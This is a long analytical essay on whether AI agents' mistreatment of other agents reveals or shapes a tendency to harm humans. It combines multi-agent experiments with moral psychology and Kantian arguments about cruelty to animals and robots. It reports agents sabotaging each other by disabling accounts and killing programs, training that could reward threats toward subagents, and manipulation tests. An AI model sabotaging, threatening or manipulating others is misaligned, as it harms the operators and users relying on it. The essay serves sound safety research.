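# Does an AI agent's mistreatment of other AI agents reveal or shape its wider character?

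## What mistreatment between AI agents is, and the two claims in dispute

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task over many steps, using tools such as files, code and messages. On its own, the model takes in text and produces text. Developers turn it into an agent by adding what the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls scaffolding: a memory, a web browser, access to a computer, and the code that connects these to the model. The agent can then plan, act, read the result and plan again, with little help from a person. It can also act on other agents. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) mentions "delegating tasks to other agents" in its definition of an agent, alongside creating files and taking actions on the web.

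Some AI agents have sabotaged each other. In an experiment from Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), three agents with incompatible instructions disabled one another's accounts and killed one another's running programs. Such mistreatment raises two questions. The first is whether an agent that mistreats other agents also tends to harm humans. The second is whether training that rewards or tolerates the mistreatment makes harm to humans more likely. Evidence on one is easy to mistake for evidence on the other, so most of the definitions below are meant to distinguish the two questions.

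### How agents come to deal with other agents

A subagent is an agent that another agent starts and directs. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, describes a typical arrangement in the documentation for its coding tool, Claude Code. A user writes a short file for each kind of subagent, such as one that reads code and suggests improvements. The file contains a description, instructions and a list of permitted tools. The main agent uses the descriptions to decide when to hand over work. The subagent then works independently, without seeing the main conversation, and returns only its results. It can start subagents of its own, down to a fixed depth. The user sees a row with the subagent's name and a few words about the task, and so may see little of how one agent addressed the other.

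*Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin and colleagues, 2026) describes a team of 1,000 agents, one lead and 999 helpers, that reproduced a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 28.7 hours. The prompt instructed the lead to split up the problem and assign the parts, and instructed the helpers to expect work from the lead and to ask if a task was unclear. The agents had no other guidance on how to organise themselves, and no researcher steered them. Under such a prompt, the model mostly determines how the lead speaks to the helpers.

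Agents also judge each other's work. In another of Anthropic's experiments, 45 agents searched open-source software for security flaws and reviewed one another's findings, while a separate arbiter agent decided which findings were both new and valid. Sometimes agents are set up to compete. The same researchers had three to eight agents set prices as rival sellers, each seeking its own profit. Agents can also end up competing because they happen to need the same thing. Cassel, Azarbal and Soligo (2026) built such a case in *Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems*, where one agent has filled a shared queue for computing time with its own jobs and a second agent, arriving later, can make no progress unless the first gives way. They also put agents in the position of a researcher whose experimental subject is another model.

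An agent's behavior in any of these positions depends on the text it receives (instructions, messages, the output of its tools) and on its weights, the billions of numbers that determine how the model responds to text. Developers can change either one separately. They can change the text by writing a new prompt, or change the weights by fine-tuning, which is further training of an existing model on a smaller set of examples. A developer might collect a few thousand transcripts of an agent managing subagents. For each transcript, the training program shifts the weights slightly so that the model becomes more likely to produce similar text. In reinforcement learning, the model makes its own attempts, a grader scores them, and the weights shift to make attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely.

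Such training can reward mistreatment even if nobody intends it to. If the grader scores only the finished code, and threats happen to get code out of subagents sooner, the training reinforces threats. The model then uses the same weights for every other task, including answering customers. Whether any of the threatening manner carries over to customers is an empirical question.

### Mistreatment and character

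Mistreatment means threats, abuse, sabotage or needless harm that one agent directs at another, whether or not the other can suffer. An agent that deletes a rival's files has sabotaged the rival's work even if the rival feels nothing, and a message that announces a penalty to force compliance is a threat whoever receives it. Cassel and colleagues find no clear evidence that settles whether AI systems have a welfare of their own. This report can define mistreatment by conduct without settling that, because the victims in both questions above are human.

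The definition includes the word "needless" because the same act can be mistreatment in one case and not in another. Confinement, surveillance, modification and shutdown appear in the literature on AI welfare as possible harms to AI systems, but Cassel and colleagues point out that they are also standard tools of AI oversight. An agent that shuts down a subagent at its operator's request has not mistreated it, whereas locking out a colleague because the colleague's work was in the way is mistreatment. Some cases are unclear, such as when an agent builds an impossible task for another model because a researcher wants to see how that model copes.

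Coldness does not count as mistreatment either. Cassel and colleagues measured welfare regard, a disposition to consider how one's acts may benefit or harm another, for that other's own sake. This is close to the opposite of mistreatment. Claude Opus 4.8 met their criteria 38% of the time across settings, and the four other models 27% to 32%. An agent that ignored a struggling agent and got on with its own task would not meet the criteria, but it would not have harmed anyone, so a low score is weak evidence of a tendency to mistreat.

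The same paper defines regard as a disposition, but uses the term "apparent" regard because researchers can observe only behaviour. An agent that shares resources may be serving some larger goal, and one that adds protections to an experiment may be avoiding anything that resembles harm. An agent that kills a competitor's program may likewise have nothing against the competitor and simply be clearing an obstacle, but the definition of mistreatment still covers what it did.

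Character is a set of dispositions to act that hold across situations and across the parties affected. A disposition concerns what an agent would do under various conditions, so one act under one condition is weak evidence for it. In one setting studied by Cassel and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.8 could give up computing capacity to a peer. It gave at close to the maximum rate when the system prompt described its role as a steward for all the agents, but its giving fell to the minimum when the prompt made it responsible for its own service. An observer who had seen the model's behavior under only one prompt would have called it generous or selfish, and would have mispredicted its behavior under the other.

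It is unclear how much character, in this sense, current models have. Zaman, Nordby and Heiding (2026), in *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent*, tested six models for manipulation, meaning influence that works by distorting or withholding information. They ranked the models in each of five tasks, including bargaining, sales and a committee vote, and compared the rankings. The average rank correlation across the ten pairs of tasks was 0.055, where 1 means the same order, 0 means no relation and −1 means a reversed order. The most manipulative model in the debate task was the least manipulative in sales. Zaman and colleagues take these results as a sign that models have no stable propensity to manipulate.

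That may be too strong. With six models, a rank correlation has to be near 0.9 before chance becomes an unlikely explanation, so a moderate common trait could go undetected. The debate score measures how far the jurors' beliefs moved, which depends on skill at persuasion as well as willingness to mislead. The rankings also come from runs in which the prompt explicitly permitted manipulation, and the models might rank differently without that permission. Claude did show some consistency across conditions. It reacted less than the other frontier models to changes in framing and incentives, and in a sixth task, where a hidden instruction told the agent to keep certain emails from its user, it almost never complied under any condition. Still, if manipulation in a debate does not predict manipulation in a sale, that is a reason not to assume that sabotage of a subagent predicts harm to a customer.

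### Signal and shaping

The signal claim is that mistreating AI agents predicts harming humans. Put as a conditional probability, with *M* for "the model mistreats agents" and *H* for "the model harms humans", it reads

P(*H* | *M*) > P(*H* | not *M*).

Someone can check this claim by observation alone, sorting models by how they treat other agents and counting the harmful ones in each group. The claim would be useful to a tester who has seen a model bully its subagents and has to decide whether to release the model.

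The shaping claim is that training or habituating a model to mistreat agents causes it to do more harm to humans. Here the probability concerns an intervention. With *T* for training that rewards or tolerates mistreatment, and with the computer scientist Judea Pearl's "do" for setting something by hand, it reads

P(*H* | do(*T*)) > P(*H* | do(not *T*)).

To test this claim, the developer has to apply the training to some copies of a model, withhold it from others, and compare the two groups, because observation alone is not enough.

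Evidence on the two claims comes from three kinds of comparison, and studies of different kinds can look similar. A comparison between models tests whether the models that treat agents worse also treat people worse. It bears directly on the signal claim but provides little evidence about shaping, because models from different companies differ in size, data, training methods and much else. Such comparisons also tend to include few models; Cassel and colleagues had five, and Zaman and colleagues had six.

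A comparison between training stages tests one model before and after some training. Testing the shaping claim requires this kind of comparison, provided that the training differs only in how agents treat each other. A clean version would fine-tune one copy of a model on transcripts of a manager agent that threatens its subagents, fine-tune a second copy on the same tasks with a civil manager, and then test both copies on tasks where the possible victims are people. Successive commercial releases of a model don't provide a clean comparison, because a company changes many things between releases.

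A comparison between situations keeps a model's weights fixed and varies its circumstances. Cassel and colleagues did this by swapping the name tags on the agents that Claude was dealing with. Claude gave resources to GPT-5.5 labeled as Opus 4.8 in 51% of runs, and to Opus 4.8 labeled as GPT-5.5 in 15% of runs. The experiment isolates the effect of a label on one model, but it cannot show what training did, since no training took place between the runs. A pattern across situations also does not establish a difference between models. If time pressure makes every model both harsher to subagents and more careless with users, the two kinds of conduct will rise and fall together within each model, but that pattern won't help a tester tell the safe models from the dangerous ones.

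### How a signal can be real and removing it useless

An invented example with 100 models shows how much the two claims can differ. Forty of the models pursue their goals ruthlessly, meaning they push aside whatever stands in the way, and the other 60 do not. Half of the ruthless models harm humans, as do a tenth of the others. Thirty of the ruthless models mistreat other agents, as do ten of the others. Within each group, models that mistreat agents are exactly as likely to harm humans as models that don't.

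| | Ruthless | Not ruthless | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistreat agents | 30 | 10 | 40 |
| … and harm humans | 15 | 1 | 16 |
| Do not mistreat agents | 10 | 50 | 60 |
| … and harm humans | 5 | 5 | 10 |

A tester who cannot observe ruthlessness has only the last column to use. Of the 40 models that mistreat agents, 16 (40%) also harm humans, compared with 10 (17%) of the 60 that do not mistreat agents. The tester would be right to look harder at the 40, but mistreatment is a rough signal, since most of those models harm no humans and 10 of the 26 models that do harm humans never mistreat an agent.

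Now suppose a developer installs a filter that blocks every threat and every act of sabotage against other agents, and changes nothing else. The number of models that harm humans stays the same, with 20 of the ruthless models and six of the others still doing so. Ruthlessness was the common cause of both kinds of conduct, and the filter doesn't change it. Someone who read the gap between 40% and 17% as cause and effect would have expected the 40 mistreaters to fall to the lower rate, which would mean about nine fewer harmful models. The developer also can no longer use how models treat other agents to identify the dangerous ones.

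Training is less precise than filtering, so it could change more than how a model treats other agents, as the shaping claim requires. Fine-tuning that rewards mistreatment might make a model more ruthless in general. If it made ten of the 60 milder models ruthless, each of the ten would go from a one-in-ten chance of harming humans to one in two, and the expected number of harmful models would rise from 26 to 30. The shaping claim would then be true, because the training would have made the models more dangerous by making them more ruthless. The claim could be true even if every developer applied the same bad training and every model mistreated agents as a result. Mistreatment would then no longer distinguish one model from another, though the training would have made them all more dangerous.

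An AI agent's mistreatment of other agents might be a sign of its character, a cause of it, both, or neither. According to the view that mistreatment reveals character, an agent that threatens or sabotages other agents does so because of dispositions that also govern how it treats people, so its conduct toward agents helps predict harm to humans. According to the view that mistreatment shapes character, training or habituation in such conduct changes those dispositions and makes harm to humans more likely. The target-specific view is that models respond to AI agents and humans as different kinds of party, so their conduct toward agents neither predicts nor causes their conduct toward people.

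## The view that mistreatment reveals character

An employee who is polite to the boss may be considerate, or may just want a promotion. The same employee has much less to gain from being polite to a cleaner, and little to fear from being rude, so how he treats the cleaner is better evidence of how he regards other people. This is the main reason to think that an AI agent's mistreatment of other agents could reveal its character.

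An act is evidence of a trait to the extent that people with the trait do it more often than people without it. Suppose 95% of considerate people and 90% of inconsiderate people are polite to their boss. Politeness to the boss then barely changes the odds that someone is considerate. But if 2% of considerate people and 20% of inconsiderate people shout at cleaners, one outburst multiplies the odds that the person is inconsiderate by ten.

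A subagent has even less power than the cleaner, and the user may never read the messages it gets from the agent in charge. An agent may also be polite to users simply because its developer's graders marked down rude replies. If those graders never looked at messages to subagents, those messages would show how the agent behaves where nobody trained it to be polite.

The inference from mistreatment to character is clearest when the agent gains nothing from the abuse, because then it can't just be removing an obstacle to its goal. Abuse that does remove an obstacle isn't very reassuring either, since a person can also be in the way.

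### What people infer from cruelty to a cat

People do draw conclusions about character from cruelty to weak victims. Tannenbaum, Uhlmann and Diermeier (2011), in *Moral signals, public outrage, and immaterial harms*, gave 68 undergraduates a story about two men who each learn that a girlfriend has been unfaithful. One beats up the girlfriend, and the other beats up her cat. On average, the students judged beating the woman to be the worse act, but thought the man who beat the cat had the worse character. The average ratings were 3.04 for the acts and 4.47 for the characters, on scales from 1 to 7 where 4 was the midpoint and higher numbers counted against the man who beat the cat.

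Side-by-side comparison might have produced this result, so the researchers ran a second study in which 273 adults each read about only one of the men and rated either his act or his character from 0 to 100. Participants again rated the cat-beater's act as less wrong than the woman-beater's (73 against 80) but his character as worse (61 against 51). The researchers also checked whether the students were just reacting to an unusual act. The students thought cat-beating was rarer, but those who thought it especially rare did not judge the man's character more harshly.

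Drawing on results like these, Uhlmann, Pizarro and Diermeier (2015) give a general account of moral judgment in *A Person-Centered Approach to Moral Judgment*. They argue that people judging a moral matter are often asking whether the person is good or bad, and treat the act as evidence. An act is stronger evidence of character if it has few plausible motives, or if it is rare or extreme. Bad acts usually count for more than good ones, because people often have ulterior motives for doing good. This account may explain the verdict on the cat-beater. The cat had done nothing to him, so jealousy explains the attack less well, and readers look for the explanation in his character.

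These studies show how people infer character, but they can't show whether the inferences are accurate, because the two men are fictional and have no later conduct to check the ratings against. The questions were also mostly about empathy, such as how sadistic each man was and whether he would feel sorry for the homeless. Participants weren't asked which man was more likely to attack a person. A participant could think the cat-beater more sadistic and still expect the other man to be the one who hits a woman again. The cat also belonged to the girlfriend, so hurting it may have been a way of hurting her, which makes it a poor stand-in for a victim with no connection to any human.

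Uhlmann and colleagues suggest that participants "may" have judged the cat-beater correctly, and cite research that links animal cruelty to antisocial behavior. The argument would have to rest on that research, because participants' ratings can't show that their judgments were correct. Landy and Uhlmann (2018), in *Morality is Personal*, argue that the findings behind the person-centered view replicate very well, but participants could make the same mistaken inference in every study.

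People sometimes seem to read too much into an act. Uhlmann and colleagues describe a study about a hospital administrator who buys equipment that will save many future patients instead of paying for one boy's operation. Participants thought he had made the right decision, but they also thought worse of his character because he seemed to lack empathy. Someone reading an agent's logs could make a similar mistake. An agent that shuts down a struggling subagent because its operator told it to may look callous, when it has only shown that it follows instructions.

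They also report a comparison between a manager who mistreats only his Black employees and one who mistreats everybody. Participants found the bigot's behavior more informative about his character, even though he harmed far fewer people. This is a problem for anyone who wants to use such judgments to predict harm, because selective mistreatment can reveal something ugly about a person and still be evidence that he treats other groups better. An agent that abuses other agents but is never rude to a human might be a similar case.

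### Cruelty to machines

People may condemn a man who beats a cat only because the cat can suffer, so robots are a harder test of the view that mistreatment reveals character. In February 2015 the company Boston Dynamics released a video of a man kicking a four-legged robot named Spot to show that it could keep its balance. Many viewers commented that they felt sorry for the robot or that the kick was cruel. The philosopher Robert Sparrow (2020), in *Virtue and vice in our relationships with robots*, sees something right in their reaction. He imagines a man who owns a white robot butler and a black one, speaks politely to the first, and swears at the second and beats it. Neither machine feels anything, but Sparrow expects many people to find the man's conduct racist and wrong.

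His explanation comes from virtue ethics, which evaluates acts by the character they express. On this view, vices consist partly of thoughts and feelings, so someone who enjoys "torturing" a robot is cruel because only a cruel person would enjoy it, whatever happens to the robot.

Sparrow does not think the same holds for kindness. In his view, a man who pats his robot dog every day and gives it treats has done nothing admirable. He offers two reasons. The first is that people are rightly more suspicious of apparent virtue than of apparent vice. An incompetent attempt at murder is still nearly as bad as murder, but an incompetent attempt to help makes observers doubt that the person meant to help. The second is that virtue, unlike cruelty, requires practical wisdom, an understanding of what is good and how the world works. A wise person knows that a robot can't benefit from kindness and so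 directs kindness elsewhere.

Coeckelbergh (2021), in *Does kindness towards robots lead to virtue?*, objects that vice requires knowledge too, since a person who sets out to do wrong has to know something about the victim and about what would count as harm. He also doubts that one false belief about a robot should stop a generally kind person from counting as kind. The first objection seems to me only partly right. A torturer does need to know what hurts, but a man who beats his robot because he wrongly believes it feels pain is surely cruel.

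Sparrow had not tested how widely people share his intuition. *Ethical Asymmetry in Human-Robot Interaction* (Wang, Bartneck and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of this with 146 adults in the United States. Each participant read four short stories about a person dealing with a robot, all set at the same level on a ten-level scale from very cruel to very kind. Participants rated the person's virtue and then how permissible the act was. If people condemn cruelty more than they praise kindness, a curve relating the two ratings should be asymmetrical. The best-fitting curve was symmetrical, and the researchers concluded that participants praised kindness as much as they condemned cruelty.

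The permissibility scale is a weak point. Answers to its three questions barely correlated (a reliability of 0.288, where 1 is perfect), and permissibility is an odd measure of kindness, since patting a robot dog and ignoring it are both permissible. The virtue ratings alone are more convincing. On a scale from 1 to 10, people in the cruelest stories mostly scored between 2 and 4, and people in the kindest mostly between 7 and 9, about equally far from the middle. So these observers did give people credit for kindness to robots. Sparrow could reply that they shouldn't have, because his claim is also about what virtue is.

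A complete asymmetry is impossible for someone trying to predict harm. If seeing a model mistreat agents raises the probability that it harms humans, then seeing no mistreatment must lower it, though the two shifts can differ greatly in size. Suppose that, in the invented example where 26 of 100 models harm humans, only five models mistreated agents and three of those five harmed humans. Seeing mistreatment would then raise the probability from 26% to 60%, while seeing none would lower it only to about 24%. Sparrow himself concedes that kindness to a robot is some evidence of a kind disposition.

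His argument supports the signal claim less than it seems to. He says that cruelty to a robot may reveal something about a person's character even if it has no implications for how that person will treat people or animals. Finding a vice of that sort would not help a tester decide whether a model is safe to release. Coeckelbergh questions whether character can be separated from consequences in this way, and asks how anyone could tell that a totally isolated agent was virtuous. The argument about robots also relies on the enjoyment a cruel person feels. When a language model writes an abusive message, nobody knows whether it feels anything, so an observer can judge only its conduct.

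### Whether one act predicts another

All of these inferences assume that traits are broad enough to show up in more than one kind of situation. Philosophers known as situationists doubt that most people have such traits. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Empirical Approaches to Moral Character* (2016) gives John Doris's definition of a global trait, from his 2002 book *Lack of Character*. A global trait is stable, meaning that it appears repeatedly in similar situations, and consistent, meaning that it also appears in very different ones. Cruelty would be one such trait. Doris accepts that behavior is often stable but argues that it is rarely consistent.

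Doris (1998), in *Persons, Situations, and Virtue Ethics*, describes an experiment at phone booths in which 14 of the 16 callers who found a planted dime in the coin return helped a stranger pick up dropped papers, compared with one of the 25 who found no dime. Later researchers had trouble replicating this result, but other studies also found large effects of circumstances on behavior. In a 1969 experiment, participants heard a crash and a woman's cries of pain from the next room. Of those who were alone, 70% tried to help, compared with 7% of those sitting beside a stranger who did nothing. In one version of Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments, 65% of participants obeyed an authority figure who pressed them to keep giving what they believed were electric shocks, up to the highest level. When two authority figures disagreed, participants stopped almost at once.

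Doris concludes that people have many local traits, such as being helpful when in a good mood, and that the same person has both good and bad ones. If AI agents are like this, a model could reliably bully subagents under deadline pressure and reliably treat customers well.

The experiments don't quite establish that conclusion. They compared groups of people in different situations, so they show that circumstances strongly affect how many people help. To find out whether the same people help each time, researchers would have to observe each person in several situations. The 35% who defied Milgram's authority figure might also have been the most likely to help the woman next door. Doris also allows that a few people may be truly virtuous or vicious, and a tester looking for dangerous models may care most about such rare cases.

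Defenders of traits have a statistical reply. A single act depends on mood, luck and many details of the situation, so it predicts another single act poorly. When an observer averages many acts, much of this noise cancels out. Suppose that, across models, harshness in any two situations involving other agents has a correlation of *r*, and that harshness toward an agent and harshness toward a human have a correlation of *c*. If a tester averages *k* acts toward agents and *k* acts toward humans, the correlation between the two averages is

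*kc* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*).

Replacing *c* with *r* gives the correlation between two sets of acts toward agents. The table shows the results when *r* is 0.2.

| Acts in each average | Agents and other agents | Agents and humans, if *c* = 0.1 | Agents and humans, if *c* = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0 |
| 10 | 0.71 | 0.36 | 0 |
| 100 | 0.96 | 0.48 | 0 |

The second column supports the defenders, since a seemingly negligible correlation of 0.2 becomes an almost perfect prediction with 100 acts on each side. The other columns show why this isn't enough by itself to support the signal claim. Averaging strengthens a link between conduct toward agents and conduct toward humans only if one exists. Without that link, a tester could observe enough acts to learn precisely how a model treats other agents and still know nothing about how it treats people.

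An average over many acts also predicts another average much better than it predicts a single act. With the same numbers, the average of 100 observed acts toward agents has a correlation of only 0.44 with one further act toward an agent. This matters if the worry is a single catastrophic act rather than a general tendency to be unpleasant.

Testers can collect far more observations of a model than psychologists can of a person, because they can run the model thousands of times. But they have to vary the situations, because running one scenario 1,000 times measures only what Doris calls stability, which he never disputed.

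### What could give a model one character

A model uses the same weights for every recipient, so it can show the same character to all of them, but it won't necessarily do so. It can usually tell from the text what kind of recipient it is dealing with, and training could teach it to be civil to users and curt with subagents as easily as it could teach it to treat both the same way. Roles alone can make a large difference. Cassel and colleagues found that Claude, Gemini and GPT models comforted a distressed subagent 43% of the time when managing it, but a struggling peer only 14% of the time.

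A model's character traits may be linked because of the text it learns from. If readers expect a man who beats a cat to be bad in other ways, writers probably create characters who fit that expectation, and a model that learns to predict their writing may learn that the traits go together. The popular theory that they do could then be more accurate for language models than for people. This is speculative, and it depends on whether models behave like characters from their training text.

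Developers can also try to train a model directly to show the same character toward other agents as toward humans. In its January 2026 constitution for Claude, which describes how the model should behave and why, Anthropic asks Claude to keep the same values with other AI systems as with humans. This is not evidence that Claude does so. If the training worked, Claude's conduct toward agents and toward people would have a common source, so each would be some guide to the other. If Claude still mistreated another agent, the tester would learn that the training had failed in at least one place, and would have a reason to check whether it had also failed with humans.

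## The view that mistreatment shapes character

Cruelty could also change the person who practises it. In William Hogarth's prints *The Four Stages of Cruelty* (1751), Tom Nero begins by tormenting animals and ends as a murderer. The *Brutalisation Argument* entry from DRZE, a German bioethics reference centre, uses the prints to illustrate the idea that cruelty to animals makes people more dangerous to each other, an idea that also lay behind early animal protection laws. Hogarth's story fits the signal claim just as well, since Nero may have been a violent boy who would have killed someone even if he had never harmed an animal. If the shaping claim is right, stopping him from tormenting animals would have made him less likely to kill.

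### The argument in Aquinas and Kant

The thirteenth-century theologian Thomas Aquinas argued in his *Summa contra Gentiles* that God provides for rational creatures for their own sakes and for other creatures as things for rational ones to use, so killing an animal is no injustice. He then had to explain why the Bible forbids some cruelty to animals, such as killing a mother bird along with her young. His reasons, in Joseph Rickaby's translation, *Of God and His Creatures*, include that harming an animal may cause some human being a loss, and that a person who practises cruelty on animals may "go on further to do the like to men". In the *Summa Theologica*, according to the Catholic reference site New Advent, he adds that God recommends kindness to animals to dispose people to pity.

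Immanuel Kant explained how mistreating animals might change a person's character. His ethics lectures survive in students' notes, and the blog post *Kant on Our Duty to Animals* (branemrys, 2018) quotes a passage from them about a man who has his dog shot because it can no longer earn a living for him. Kant thinks the man breaks no duty to the dog, because it cannot judge, but damages "the kindly and humane qualities in himself" that he ought to show to people. Kant considers animals analogues of humanity. In his view, a dog's long and faithful service resembles human merit, so a man who rewards it cultivates his duties to humanity.

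In *The Metaphysics of Morals* (1797), Kant writes that cruelty to animals dulls a person's shared feeling of the animals' suffering. He says this weakens a natural disposition that is "very serviceable to morality in one's relations with other people" (translation used in Korsgaard's *Fellow Creatures*, 2004).

Aquinas and Kant together suggest roughly this argument:

1. People owe nothing to animals themselves. (Moral)
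2. People owe it to one another not to be cruel. (Moral)
3. Cruelty to animals dulls a person's sympathy. (Empirical)
4. A person with dulled sympathy is more likely to harm other people. (Empirical)
5. Without a good reason, people ought not to make themselves more likely to wrong those to whom they owe duties. (Moral)
6. So people ought not to be cruel to animals without a good reason, and they owe this to human beings. (Conclusion)

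The duty that follows from this view is indirect. In *A Reconsideration of Indirect Duties Regarding Non-Human Organisms*, Svoboda defines an indirect duty as one that concerns a being but exists because of a direct duty to someone, possibly oneself.

Premises 3 and 4 are empirical, and together they make the shaping claim about animals instead of AI agents. Someone who believes that animals have rights will reject premise 1 but can accept premises 3 and 4. The argument needs both to be true, and the size of the overall effect is the product of the two effects they describe. Suppose that a habit of cruelty lowers sympathy by 0.3 standard deviations, and that losing one standard deviation of sympathy makes violence 20% more frequent. The habit would then make violence only about 6% more frequent, unless cruelty also affects violence in some way that doesn't depend on sympathy.

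Premise 4 is less obvious than it looks. Surgeons get used to cutting people open without becoming dangerous. Svoboda points out that Kant himself describes a man who is cold and indifferent to others' suffering but helps them anyway, out of duty. Such a man could lose what little sympathy he has and still behave well.

Korsgaard's view of the emotions makes the premise more plausible. She thinks Kant treats sympathy as something like a taste for helping, which happens to coincide with duty. On the Aristotelian view she prefers, sympathy can be a way of perceiving the reasons to help. A person with dulled sympathy might then fail to notice that someone needs help, in which case a sense of duty would be of little use. Kant is concerned with preserving a feeling that supports morality from outside. As Korsgaard points out, he does not have in mind Aristotelian habituation, in which people become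 kind or cruel by repeatedly acting that way. The difference matters for AI agents because an agent might acquire something like a habit even if it has no feelings to dull.

Kant also says in his lectures that how people treat animals reveals their character. *Implications for the treatment of animals* (2010) quotes his remark that "we can judge the heart of a man by his treatment of animals", which could be true even if cruelty never changed anyone. Translations of another line differ. Svoboda quotes a version in which a person who is cruel to animals "is also no less hardened towards men", while Levine, in *Korsgaard on animals and ethics*, quotes one in which he "becomes hard also in his dealings with men". Only the second describes a change. Kant probably meant both, since just before this line he warns that a man who does not practise kindness to animals may lose his humane feelings.

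### Why cruelty would spread from animals to people

The American philosopher Robert Nozick, in *Constraints and Animals*, an excerpt from his 1974 book *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, finds premise 3 puzzling. He asks why killing animals should make someone more likely to kill people, if it really is all right to do anything to animals and the person keeps the line between animals and people clearly in mind. Someone who enjoys hitting a baseball does not become more likely to hit a head. He also asks whether butchers commit more murders than other people who have knives around. Kant seems to have had the opposite intuition about butchers. Korsgaard notes that his lectures mention that England kept butchers off juries because people thought the trade accustomed them to death.

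Nozick accepts that whether such "spillover" happens is an empirical question, but he is puzzled about why it would. Kant's analogy between animals and people offers one answer. A dog whimpers and flinches much as a child does, so a man who keeps beating it has to ignore reactions that would also stop him from beating a child. Hitting a baseball produces no such reactions. Branemrys similarly argues that people deal with dogs using the same skills and habits they use with other people. If this is right, spillover should increase the more the victim resembles a human being. Knowing the difference between a dog and a child may not prevent it, since people's feelings often don't follow their beliefs, as when they cry at films.

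A second answer is that most people who torment a cat probably believe the cat matters at least a little. If so, they are getting practice at going against their conscience, which could make it easier to do so again with a human victim. Nozick's puzzle leaves this out because he imagines someone who believes he is doing nothing wrong. On this account, spillover should be weakest in people who sincerely think the victim doesn't count.

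The dissertation *Reconsidering the Status of Animals in Kant's Ethics* (2004) raises a problem for the analogy. Kant thinks that people who treat animals as if they were owed something are making a mistake, but his argument encourages them to make use of the resemblance between animals and people that leads to it. According to the dissertation, he should have advised people not to make the mistake. That advice may be hard to follow. If people feel sympathy when a dog whimpers, whatever they believe about animals, being kind to the dog may be easier than learning not to react.

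### Whether the wrong depends on the effect

Tom Regan raised a different objection in *The Case for Animal Rights*, in a passage that the Japanese blog chine-mori (2020) reproduces. As Regan reads Kant, torturing a child who is not yet a moral agent is wrong only because of its effect on the torturer's character. Regan imagines someone who forces himself to torture one child, finds he has no taste for it, and never does it again. No habit of cruelty forms, so Kant's argument cannot explain why the act was wrong.

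Korsgaard would reject the example, because she thinks young children count as rational beings in Kant's sense even though they cannot yet reason well. But the objection also works for animals. Svoboda describes a "principled anthropocentrist" who has trained himself to distinguish sharply between humans and other creatures and to regard harm to those creatures as morally irrelevant. He tortures kittens for fun and treats people no worse as a result. If the only reason to spare kittens is that torturing them endangers people, he has no reason to stop.

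James Skidmore, in *Duties to Animals* (2001), also reads Kant as basing the duty on its effects, and considers this a failure of Kant's moral theory. Svoboda calls this reading the orthodox interpretation and adds that it hardly yields a duty at all, because a man whose sympathy has faded can still do everything he owes to other people. Avoiding cruelty to animals would then be sensible advice for him rather than a requirement.

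Regan's and Skidmore's objections concern what makes cruelty wrong, and they do little to weaken the claim that cruelty shapes character. Cruelty can tend to make people more dangerous even if it leaves a few unaffected, just as smoking causes cancer even though many smokers never get it. The principled anthropocentrist matters if many people are like him, or if training can reliably produce such a character. Svoboda stipulates that the man treats people as well as before, so the example can't show how common such people are.

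Camenzind (2021), in *Kantian Ethics and the Animal Turn*, reports two replies from defenders of Kant. Lara Denis emphasises that Kant's duties regarding animals extend even to insects, and Patrick Kain doubts that Kant demands much less regard for animals than rival theories do. Kant forbids painful experiments for mere speculation when other methods would do, for instance, and requires gratitude to old horses and dogs. Camenzind objects that animals' interests still count for nothing in themselves, so Kant never weighs an animal's pain against the human benefit.

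Another reply is that cruelty violates a duty to oneself, whatever happens afterwards. Broadie and Pybus report that Regan, before his book, read Kant as saying that people who maltreat animals either treat rationality in themselves or others as a mere means or risk doing so. The risk concerns the effects of maltreatment, but someone who already treats himself as a mere means has done wrong even if there are no further effects.

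*The Metaphysics of Morals* supports this reading, because Kant writes there that cruelty to animals is contrary to a human being's duty to himself. Camenzind classes this duty as perfect, meaning that it forbids a particular kind of act, and concludes that cruelty is impermissible even if it affects no third party. Svoboda derives it from a broader duty to develop a virtuous character, which Kant calls imperfect because it requires people to adopt an aim. In Svoboda's version, anyone who knowingly causes unnecessary harm to an animal erodes a virtue or develops a vice, so even the principled anthropocentrist has a reason not to harm the kittens.

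Camenzind thinks this reading also protects Kant from the complaint that he relies on doubtful psychology, which Camenzind believes applies only to the lectures. That seems too generous, because Kant's stated reason in the same passage of *The Metaphysics of Morals* is that cruelty dulls sympathy, which is premise 3. The duty to oneself removes the need for premise 4, but premise 3 could still be false of some people. Svoboda could avoid this problem by defining virtue so that anyone who tortures kittens has less of it. The anthropocentrist would then be less virtuous by definition, but this would not be evidence about the risk to his neighbors.

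Kant believed that people can have duties only to beings whose wills can place others under an obligation, which excludes animals. Korsgaard, by contrast, argues that his theory supports obligations to animals. In Prospect's *The philosophical necessity of animal rights*, she starts from the fact that people treat what is good for them as good absolutely. Much of what is good for people, such as food and freedom from pain, is good for them because they are animals, so they have no basis for denying that the good of other animals matters too. Müller (2022), in *Korsgaard's Duties towards Animals*, objects that the resulting duties are still indirect, like Kant's. If Korsgaard is right, though, cruelty to animals is wrong even if premises 3 and 4 are both false. Her argument therefore provides no evidence that cruel people become more dangerous.

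### Robots as victims

The argument can apply even when the victim cannot suffer. Kate Darling, who studies how people relate to robots, applied it to machines in *Extending Legal Protection to Social Robots* (2012). Social robots are built to interact with people, who tend to respond to them as if they were alive even when they know the robots are not. A small child, for example, might see little difference between kicking a robot and kicking a cat. Darling suggested that violence toward lifelike robots could desensitise people, and that this might justify laws protecting such robots, like those against animal abuse.

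Coeckelbergh, who criticised Sparrow's account of kindness to robots, has also defended a version of the shaping claim. In *How to Use Virtue Ethics for Thinking About the Moral Standing of Social Robots* (2021), he argues that abusing a robot damages the abuser's character, especially when the abuse becomes habitual. He thinks virtue ethicists pay too little attention to the practices and bodily habits through which people acquire their characters. This process is closer to the habituation that Korsgaard contrasts with Kant's view, and it could affect even someone who feels no sympathy for the robot.

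*Moral Spillover in Human-AI Interaction* (Manoli and Pauketat, 2023) defines moral spillover as the transfer of moral attitudes or behaviors from one setting to another. The transfer can be negative, as when someone who is rude to an AI at home becomes more likely to be rude to one at work. It can also run from machines to people, the direction that concerns Darling.

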